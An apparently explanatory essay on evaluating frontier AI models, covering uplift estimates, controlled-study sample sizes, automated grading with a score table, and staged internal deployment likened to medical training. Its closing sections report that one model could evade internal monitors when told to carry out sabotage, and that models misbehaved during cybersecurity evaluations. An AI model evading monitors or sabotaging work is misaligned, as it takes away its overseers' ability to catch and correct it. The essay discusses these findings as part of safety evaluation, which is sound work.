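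An outside estimate may not settle a decision either. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared that its latest model had crossed a threshold for automated research. Whether a factor of 1.9 is too high depends on where the company set the threshold and how clearly it defined it, which more careful measurement can't change.

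Expert forecasts are another option. They don't depend on employees, and a group can update them more often than it can build a new benchmark. But outside forecasters may lack important information about an unreleased model, and their knowledge soon becomes outdated because the field changes so quickly. Forecasts are probably most useful for deciding which dangers to test for next.

Controlled studies avoid the guesswork in Anthropic's biology exercise by randomly giving some participants a model and others only ordinary tools, then comparing the results. Suppose 30% of people succeed at a task without a model and 50% with one. A study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With 16 in each, it could reliably detect only differences of nearly 50 percentage points or more.

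Such studies are also slow. One on biological weapons development took months, longer than the gap between many model releases. METR ran one on programmers' productivity in 2025, but by early 2026 it found the method less reliable and was considering surveys and observational data instead. Controlled studies can't serve as the final check on each model, but they can still test an assumption that many later decisions rely on, for example that a model with a certain benchmark score gives an amateur little practical help.

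### Artificial Analysis returns to automatic grading

Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, uses a model judge in its GDPval-AA instead of OpenAI's paid human graders. This makes it practical to test each new model soon after release, but it loses the comparison with a human professional.

Version 5 of the company's Intelligence Index, released in October 2026, is similarly automated. When it appeared, Lambert (2026) argued in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much more about how to raise scores than anyone knows about how to build meaningful benchmarks for the best models. Automatic grading makes testing faster and cheaper, but it doesn't solve that problem.

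Results from another of the company's tests, AA-Briefcase, show how much the method of grading can matter. It covers office work and gives each model two scores, one from a rubric and one from direct comparisons with other models' work. Anthropic lists both:

| Model | Rubric score | Comparison score (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 |
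| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |

Opus 5.5 ranks fourth on the rubric but first in direct comparisons of the models' work. Gemini 4 Carbon scores slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on the rubric, but under the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer Opus 5.5's work to Gemini's about 75% of the time.

The preference could reflect real quality that the rubric didn't capture or only attractive formatting, and the scores alone can't show which. A few dozen blind comparisons by people who do this kind of work would give a good indication. Until then, a company choosing between the two models would get conflicting results from the same test.

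### Staged approval in practice

Regulators have so far asked for expert-style methods alongside benchmarks. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, published in July 2025, mentions benchmarks, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people among the methods developers can use. It also calls for qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Signing the code is voluntary, and it does not require developers to put a model through the sequence of examinations and supervised work that a doctor completes.

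People in medicine have discussed staged approval for AI much more than they have used it. Utah's arrangement for prescription renewals is a real example, but it covers only one narrow task.

AI companies have gone further with their own models. OpenAI tightened its controls after an incident exposed weaknesses in how it ran training and evaluations. According to its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model of this kind must now pass alignment evaluations before staff can use it, then go through a period of restricted use before it becomes widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Software monitors the model's work throughout and alerts people who can stop it. When OpenAI released Astra, it started with a limited group of organisations. Anthropic likewise gives Mythos, the version of its model with looser safeguards, only to organisations and individuals it has vetted.

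These stages resemble a trainee's progress towards independent practice, but they are much shorter, and software does most of the supervising. OpenAI planned to extend access to Astra from the first organisations to its paying customers within days. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage. Nobody gives it such an instruction in ordinary use, and in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings.

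A company can also change its judgement of a model after seeing how it behaves under supervision. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. A hospital would similarly reassess a trainee who had passed every exam and then made a worrying mistake on the ward.
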